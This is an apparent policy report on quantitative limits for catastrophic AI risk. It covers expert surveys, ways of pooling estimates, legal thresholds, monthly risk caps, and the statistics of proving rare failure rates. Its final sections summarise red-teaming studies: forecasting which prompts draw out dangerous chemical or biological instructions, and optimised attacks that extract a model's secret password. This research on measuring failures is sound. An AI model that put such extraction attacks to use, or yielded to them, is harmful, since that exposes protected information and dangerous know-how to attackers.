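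Some researchers give conditional estimates instead. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti on questions such as how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled a further 10 percent of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. An estimate like this can be prepared in advance, but it cannot be used until a study has measured AI's effect on students.

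### Invented catastrophes, priced by insurers

Where no record exists, analysts can estimate risk from imagined events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round should move some from the third group to the second.

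Their precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The request specified the wind and the area of contamination. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate losses from an event that has never happened, but weaker evidence that they can estimate its probability, because the request covered only losses. Probability is also harder to estimate because a bomb at that corner at that hour has almost no chance of occurring, so the underwriters would have to estimate the probability of the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents.

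Of all the proposals, this one leads most directly to an exceedance curve. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate and each causes a random loss. If the rate is r per year and the chance that a catastrophe costs at least x is S(x), the probability of at least one such loss in a year is

1 − exp(−r × S(x))

which gives one curve for each pair of assumptions about r and S. If several underwriters worked separately, their curves would form a family.

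The tail of each curve depends heavily on the distribution chosen for S. The simplest version of the model uses an exponential distribution. If the average loss is $1 billion, this gives each catastrophe a 2 in a billion probability of causing a loss above $20 billion. A Pareto distribution, a common choice for fat tails, with the same average and a tail exponent of 1.5 gives a probability of 2 in 1,000, about a million times as high. Carpenter and colleagues note that far more complicated models are possible. The stories could settle the choice of distribution only if they included enough very large losses to show how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

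### What 272 experts expect

Researchers can also estimate risk by asking experts directly instead of building a risk model. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For each risk over the next five years, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy.

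The panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safety measures in place, the average stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent probability over five years is about 2.1 percent per year.

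These answers are the closest thing published so far to a family of exceedance curves. Adding up an expert's probabilities from the most severe level down, as Kaplan and Garrick did with accidents, gives a four-point curve for each risk. The study's data are public, so anyone could draw the curves for all 272 experts and see how far apart they are.

But the curves would not suit a limit on a particular system. They describe the effects of all AI, so no developer could be held to them. The levels combine deaths, financial loss and political harm, and an expert may have had any of these in mind. The risks also overlap. Using AI to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If all the catastrophes were the same event, the panel's estimates would imply a 21.5 percent chance of at least one. If they were independent, 18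 risks of 10 percent each would already make it 85 percent.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of the panel's beliefs, which are not calibrated against real frequencies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the highest figure, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. A regulator who read it as the range of expert opinion would greatly underestimate that disagreement.

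### How pooling decides the verdict

Averaging is only one way to combine a panel's answers into a single estimate. Suppose three assessors estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe from an AI system at 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent, and the limit is 1 percent.

| Way of pooling | Result | Meets a limit of 1 percent? | Equivalent rule for scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4 percent | No | Mean rule with equal weights |
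| Geometric mean | 0.2 percent | Yes | None |
| Median | 0.1 percent | Yes | 50 percent percentile rule |
| Maximum | 10 percent | No | Every-scenario rule |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three estimates. It suits quantities that differ by multiples, and analysts may prefer it if they find 3.4 percent too close to the most pessimistic view.

Which mean is right depends on why the assessors disagree. If each has a different theory of how the system could fail, and exactly one theory is correct, the law of total probability gives the arithmetic mean. If all three are estimating the same underlying risk and their errors are random multiples, the geometric mean is a good estimate of the middle of the range, but it is too low to compare with a limit because the true risk may be far above the middle. If those errors are lognormal and as large as the spread of the three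 answers suggests, the overall probability is about 1.5 percent, which also exceeds the limit.

The geometric mean is also easy to manipulate. If the most optimistic assessor went from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 0.2 to about 0.05 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. If any assessor put the risk at zero, the geometric mean would be zero. The median has the weakness that EPA found in it for the New Mexico repository, since it would not change even if the third assessor went from 10 percent to certainty.

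The arithmetic mean depends on who is on the panel. Adding eight more assessors who each say 0.01 percent would lower it to 0.9 percent, and the system would pass. With the original three, the system passes only if the pessimist's weight is below about 0.095. The dispute is then whether the pessimist has at least a one-in-ten chance of being right, which reviewers can judge from the pessimist's reasons.

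SaferAI uses several of these rules at different stages. It shows human experts the median of their first answers before they revise them, to limit the influence of outliers. It takes the arithmetic mean of the simulated experts' estimates. For the final distribution of losses, each simulation run takes all its values from one expert, picked at random with equal chances. This amounts to an equally weighted mean across experts.

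Each expert's values need to be kept together because averaging the inputs across experts first can change the forecast. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 1 percent chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 10 percent chance. Their separate forecasts are 0.1 and 10 successful attacks, which average about 5. Averaging the inputs first gives 55 attacks with a 5.5 percent chance, or about 3 successes.

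Discussion can also change the verdict before anyone pools the estimates. If the assessor who said 10 percent lowered that estimate to 2 percent after learning that the median was 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean would be 0.7 percent and the system would pass. The assessor may have learned something from the others or just given way. A regulator can tell which happened only if the safety case includes the first-round estimates and the reasons for each change.

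## Which probability limits have been proposed for AI, and what would they allow?

A pooled estimate can show whether a risk is acceptable only if there is a limit to compare it with. Most AI laws and company policies state how bad a catastrophe must be for the rules to apply, but not how probable it may be. The most prominent numerical proposal is a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Over a year, that cap allows a probability about a million times as high as the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, and for a far worse outcome.

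### Severity without probability

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, sets a similar threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that every current US bill on frontier AI defines catastrophe by such figures, with a death threshold between 50 and 100. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center chose the American figures for a study of AI-enabled terrorism because frontier AI laws already use them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

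A severity threshold like this sets a level of harm but no probability, so it can't be plotted as a point on a limit chart. It also treats all harms above the threshold alike. An event that kills 51 people and one that kills a million both count as catastrophic, so a single probability added to the definition would apply to both.

The laws describe likelihood in words. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, uses the same wording. One of the framework's options would let a government agency act when an assessment finds that a developer's models pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed that governments be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". A regulator could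 read any of these phrases as one in ten or one in a million.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave that reading to a judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays reporting by Politico, an independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would examine the developer and its models. If the evaluator saw a risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or of $1 billion in damage, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. If the evaluator put the chance of such an event at 1 in 2,000 per year, judges could disagree about whether the risk was material or remote without misreading the law.

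The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on procedure but also sets no probability limit. Under the code, each developer defines in advance which risks it will accept, normally as tiers based on measurable capabilities. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The developer must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

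Companies' own policies are no more precise. SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind. A company using one names an ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. The threshold sets when the company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

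### Numbers from other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has set a probability limit for accidents of almost exactly the severity in the American laws. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its policy statement, treats the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the activity has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people.

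Applying the British limit to SB 53's definition would make it a strict test. Anterola and colleagues' values for one frontier model imply that public access to it would add about 0.0026 attacks costing $1 billion or more per year, or one every 380 years, which is 13 times the limit. Restricting access to vetted customers would probably cut the model's exposure to less than a thirteenth of its public level, allowing the developer to comply.

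The Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances is much stricter. It allows a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill 100 or more. Each tenfold rise in deaths lowers the allowed probability a hundredfold. Local authorities may depart from the guideline if they justify the decision. HSE's policy sets a limit only at 50 deaths, which analysts usually extend so that each tenfold rise in deaths lowers the allowed probability tenfold.

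| Deaths | British limit, extended | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 2.5 million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths is 100 times stricter than the British line and 100 times looser than the Dutch one. At a million deaths, the British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of ten million, almost entirely because their slopes differ. Neither country designed its line for harms of that size, which few industrial sites could cause, so they are least useful as precedents for the events that worry AI regulators most.

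Aircraft certification guidance in the US and Europe limits the probability of any single failure condition that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. The regulators who chose this figure assumed roughly 100 such conditions per aircraft, which gives a combined probability of one in ten million per flight hour. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a 1 in 3,300 chance per year of being lost this way, which is slightly looser than HSE's 1 in 5,000. A limit per interaction would similarly obscure an AI system's yearly risk.

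The size of the regulated unit matters as much as the unit of time. Neil Thompson, a co-author of Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts, said in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that nuclear power or aviation would treat a 10 percent probability of catastrophe as intolerable. But nuclear limits apply to one plant, while the experts were judging all AI everywhere. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the level at which the NRC becomes reluctant to allow increases, the chance of core damage at any of them would be about 4 percent per year. That is roughly twice the yearly equivalent of the experts' 10 percent over five years. Thompson's conclusion still holds, because the experts were estimating the chance of something like a million deaths, and most core damage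 accidents would kill few people or none.

### Total risk or added risk

A limit can apply to all the risk in which a system plays a part (absolute risk) or only to the increase over the risk that would exist without it (marginal risk). The phrase "materially contribute" in the American definitions seems closer to marginal risk.

A limit on marginal risk seems fairer to a careful developer than an absolute limit. Stephen Casper, one of the Belfer Center researchers, expects most of the danger of AI-enabled terrorism to come from poorly safeguarded commercial models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company with strong safeguards can do little about attackers who use someone else's model, but an absolute limit could penalise the company for their attacks.

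But a marginal limit can approve every developer while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 50 people is 0.0001 per year without AI. Two companies offer equally useful public models, and the chance is 0.0021 if either or both are available. Withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other. Both companies therefore pass any marginal limit, although together they have added 0.002 per year, ten times the British figure.

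Measuring the increase from a baseline without any frontier AI would close this gap, but a company's result would then depend partly on its rivals. Freezing the baseline at a fixed date is easier to administer, though the baseline becomes more artificial every year. For reactors, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows a moderate increase in risk only if the plant's total risk is low enough. That works because one owner controls everything that counts towards the plant's total. No company controls the total for AI, so a regulator would have to divide the allowed total among companies.

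### One percent a month

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with four options for domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents them as the product of a week's work, intended to prompt discussion.

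The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another sets minimum shares of a company's computing power, such as 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes. A third restricts companies to older models, perhaps nine months old, when they use AI to do AI research. The fourth is a maximum level of risk, for example "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would regulate based on their estimates. Existential risk here broadly means the risk of human extinction or permanently losing control of the future to AI.

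Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal because it targets risk directly. Unlike a computing limit, a risk cap gives a company reason to choose a safer method that uses ten times as much computing power, since that method lowers its assessed risk and leaves it more room to continue. A company with a strong safety case could advance and then use its more capable models for safety research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the option takes longer to prepare and that, because risk assessment is subjective, it is less robust than the others to a malicious or incompetent government. Auditors would also need to be able to tell when a company is using its AI systems to automate AI research.

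Risk accumulates under a 1% monthly cap for each company. If n companies all stay exactly at the cap for m months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿᵐ.

| Time at the cap | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 12 months | 11 percent | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| 18 months | 17 percent | 42 percent | 60 percent |
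| 30 months | 26 percent | 60 percent | 78 percent |

The project estimates that the most dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed. The table shows the most risk the cap would allow, and companies would spend some months well below it. If the companies' risks are not independent, for example because they rely on the same flawed safety method, the combined figure could be lower, but not lower than the one-company column. Keeping the total for three companies over 18 months to 1 percent would require a cap of about 0.019 percent a month, or 1 in 5,400.

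If the catastrophe killed everyone, a cap of 1 percent a month would allow about 80 million expected deaths per company per month. No regulator of another hazard has knowingly accepted anything close to that. The cap looks reasonable to people who think the alternative is much worse, which fits Kaplan and Garrick's view that no risk is acceptable in isolation. The project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

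The cap would hardly matter if assessors had lower estimates. The experts cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The second figure averages about 0.007 percent a month, roughly 1/140 of the cap for a single company, so the cap would never stop a company if assessors shared that view. It would restrict companies only if the assessors were already alarmed, and the choice of assessors could matter more than the choice between 1 and 2 percent. The government would also need a rule for combining the assessors' estimates, because the median and the arithmetic mean can fall on opposite sides of the cap.

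### Keeping a cap and a deadline together

A strict cap slows development, and the project's members also worry that a slow leader could lose to a rival country. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model built on the project's judgements to ask whether a government can promise both a monthly cap and a limit on delay. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader has at most 30 months.

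In the model, the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

(danger from running the current model + danger from training a stronger one) × e⁻ˢ

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1 per month. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 per month. Gan sets the cap at 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
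2. If safety research received all the computing power and were as productive as the project's judgements imply, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months.
3. That fits into 30 months, but it stops fitting if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. Below that point, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also finds a policy that works down to 0.69 times the assumed productivity. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development takes an eighth of the company's capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the service's value over five years. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 2 percent at the assumed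 productivity and 8 percent at 0.69 times that.

Lowering the cap to exactly 1 percent per company makes little difference, because the required knowledge grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. On Gan's formulas, the point below which no policy works rises from 0.57 to 0.64, and the point at which the year of learning is enough rises from 0.69 to 0.77. If the limit were instead borrowed from reactors, at one in 10,000 per year for all companies together, the companies would exceed it on the first day. That limit allows a monthly hazard of about 0.000008, and in this scenario the first model already has a hazard of 0.00235, about 280 times as high.

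Gan's guarantee has to hold at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, so it is an every-scenario rule in which the scenarios differ only in how well safety research works. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that safety research is only half as productive as assumed, and otherwise accepts the assumption. After a year of learning, the hazard at the last step would be about 0.18 per month in the bad case, nearly four times the cap of 0.0492, and 0.006 in the good case. The mean is about 0.042, so the mean rule approves the policy, while the every-scenario rule rejects it because of the bad case. The mean rule would also reject the policy if the chance of the bad case were above about 24 percent, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research well enough to say whether 20 or 30 percent is the better guess.

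The cap only loosely limits the total probability of catastrophe. A company could comply with a 30-month limit throughout and still leave that probability at 77 percent. The model's policies do far better only because their hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period. Gan suggests a budget for the cumulative hazard instead, which would limit the probability directly. A budget of 0.1 for the whole period would keep the probability to 9.5 percent.

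The scenario adopts the project's pessimistic assumptions. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the probability of catastrophe, and that the feasibility results hold at lower probabilities only because the model then lowers the cap in proportion. The model also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard accurately each month, and supporters and critics of risk caps disagree mainly about whether they can.

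### The dispute over pacing by safety cases

The main argument for a numerical limit is that it lets the public and its representatives decide how much risk to accept, while specialists estimate how much risk a system poses. Without a number, whoever judges a risk to be "acceptable", usually the developer, makes both judgements. A number also lets outsiders check whether two companies were treated the same way.

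*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) rejects such numbers for existential risk, though it supports quantitative forecasting in general. It argues that people trust probabilities because most come from a tested method, but these do not, so quoting them gives intuitions unwarranted authority. It also argues, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

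Whether unreliable estimates are a reason to reject a cap depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, so an unreliable estimate counts against the developer. It counts against the state if the state has to justify each restriction. The objection to caps is weaker for limits on narrower harms such as cyberattacks, where analysts can check at least some of the inputs against records.

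The AI Futures Project has since published a case against its own favoured option, at least as a first step. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes the version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy and must halt development if it cannot. Westover argues that deployment is only part of the danger, because thieves could steal a company's methods or models even if the company never released anything. Westover also warns that a company that continues until it reaches the limit may be unable to stop in time. A rule that blocks releases could also discourage companies from deploying models or testing them on risky tasks, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

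Gan's scenario supports the worry about braking. At full speed, the hazard crosses the cap in month 13 and reaches 24 times the cap by month 18, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. An assessment three months out of date could miss most of it. The objection about theft is weaker against the August proposal, which caps all the risk a company incurs. Assessors could count theft and internal use under such a cap if the government told them to.

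Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would approve dangerous models. Regulators could also favour some companies over others, since it is hard to write down what a good safety case looks like. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, raises a similar concern about mandatory risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that companies would find hard to game, and points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another policy of its own.

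For now, Westover prefers rules that need no estimate of risk. One would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Another would cap the computing power they use for such research at zero, or at 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, security would improve and a science of risk assessment would develop. Westover argues that incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face already show that proceeding at full speed is unsafe, so a regulator does not need a probability to justify slowing down.

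These rules still depend on a judgement about risk, because someone has to decide that six months is enough. But the government makes that judgement once, in public, and auditors then check dates and computing records, which are much harder to dispute than a monthly probability. The rules don't, however, respond to what safety research achieves. Gan compared several of these rules across ten versions of the model.

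| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum computing shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Older models only for AI research | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |
| Monthly risk cap | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |

The cap has both the best and the worst result. The rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most dependable, which supports Westover's case for limits on computing power but does not support the delay on new models. If safety research achieves nothing, a delay keeps the world longer at the stage where the models are most dangerous, and Gan finds that a 21-month delay then raises the probability by about 17 percentage points. These results all assume perfect enforcement, which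 favors the cap most because it is the rule that depends on measuring the hazard.

The project still supports risk assessment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a response to a new essay by Amodei, Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, licensed testers and a government power to block both releases and internal training. Lifland concedes that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts this is possible without many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows, and so thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

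The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would have a modest effect. Lifland's model predicts that barring a new model from AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day trial period would delay it by about two weeks if it lasted throughout.

A regulator can also use a probability limit without requiring monthly estimates of a company's risk. The government would choose the limit, analysts would work out once which capabilities, with which safeguards, are likely to breach it, and auditors would test for those capabilities. The think tank IFP proposes something close to this for automated AI research, in which crossing thresholds on particular activities would give companies an incentive to move resources into making the work safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. The analysts' estimate would still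 have to be right, but developers, auditors and critics could argue about it before a release depended on it. Analysts would also have to revise it whenever attackers or safeguards changed, so that the capability thresholds still matched the limit.

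## How small a probability can a developer demonstrate?

To show that a system meets any of these limits, a developer needs evidence that a probability is small. The most direct evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, and a longer series can support a smaller probability.

### What a clean test record proves

The calculation is the one that gave 299 draws for the worst 1 percent of scenarios, with failed trials in place of bad scenarios. If a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave open at 95 percent confidence:

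p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and statisticians call the rule the "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient suffered during a trial. If 3,000 patients took the drug, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Because the limit is not an estimate of the true frequency, a side effect first seen after the drug goes on sale can be given a frequency that is too high.

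A developer needs fewer trials to demonstrate a given failure rate at a lower confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. If one of n trials fails, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs more trials to demonstrate the same rate.

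The table uses invented prices, one cent for a short automated exchange and $10 for a long task by an AI agent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion |

A limit of one in a billion per exchange looks feasible to demonstrate in this table, but most proposed limits are per year. If a system handles N exchanges a year and fails in each with probability p, its yearly probability of failure is about N × p, and n trials without a failure bound it at 3N/n. To show that it is below a limit L, a developer therefore has to test 3/L years' worth of use. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year would take 15,000 years' worth, and Buhl and colleagues' 1 in 10 million would take 30 million.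 These figures don't depend on how heavily the system is used, because heavier use raises both the yearly probability of failure and the number of exchanges in a year's worth of testing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion about aircraft. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers remove bugs did not help. For one program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

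Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives few inputs and processes each one quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight computer receives about ten inputs a second, but some dangerous uses of AI are rare. If attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, 15,000 years of attempts can be simulated in 15 million trials. The developer then has to show that the simulated attempts resemble the real ones, which is difficult when attackers change their methods in response to the safeguards.

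### Prior beliefs and moving targets

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers what an assessor should believe after software has run without failure. If the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). The software therefore has an even chance of surviving another t hours, so a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million must have believed before testing that the median was already close to a million.

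A developer's track record adds little. On the same assumption of initial ignorance, if all n past projects succeeded, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first ten models all met a standard would have a one-in-twelve chance of missing it with the eleventh, and that assumes the new model is like the old ones.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but it had shifted the doubt to the test environment and the method of judging whether answers are correct. AI developers often use another model to judge answers. If that model randomly misses half of all failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. If it cannot recognise one kind of failure, the ceiling does not cover that kind, however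 large n is.

The rule of three also assumes that the developer chooses n in advance. Developers usually check results as they go and stop when they are satisfied, which makes an ordinary 95 percent bound wrong more than 5 percent of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. The bound applies to the probability that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, since developers can fix or prepare for the known kinds.

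The classic estimate of the chance that the next trial produces a new kind of failure, by the statistician I. J. Good, is the share of trials that produced a kind seen exactly once. If 10,000 sessions turn up 20 kinds of failure once each, the next session has about a 0.2 percent chance of producing a new kind. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than one based on Good's estimate, even though the older bound made no allowance for checking the results repeatedly during testing. If n tests reveal no failures, no such method can give a bound below 3/n. Li and colleagues' bound also counts a deleted file and a catastrophe as one failure each. If the developer fixes a failure by retraining the model, they largely have to start gathering evidence again, because a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount.

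### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

Extrapolation can estimate smaller probabilities than counting failures can, because a test contains more information than pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying, and a developer with access to the model's output probabilities can measure that chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than they tested. For each tested prompt, they calculate p, the probability of the harmful output, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

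Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful output about once in 60 tries, although no prompt in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

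The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The method gives no confidence bound. The team tested it only up to a thousandfold extrapolation, and drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same source.

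Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail. For all eleven language models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest chance that a prompt would produce a reply opening with an offensive word. One cause is that the tail curves away from the fitted line. Another is that some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of an attack missing from the test.

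To remedy this, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set during training, use results on the first to forecast results on the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold, or the error itself almost eightfold. A gentler version that barely changed the model improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

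A regulator who rewarded only accurate forecasts would create a bad incentive, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, the trained model never leaked the password in 8,064 longer replies, compared with 388 leaks before training. By the rule of three, the leak rate on those prompts is below about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems.

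Researchers have estimated smaller probabilities on much simpler problems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small models produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the distribution of inputs is known exactly. Importance sampling, in this case a search for inputs that trigger the output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where this search often finds nothing and so gives an estimate of zero. Its method replaces the single search with a series of stages, each of which keeps the internal states closest to the rare output. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the states reach a probability of one in a billion.

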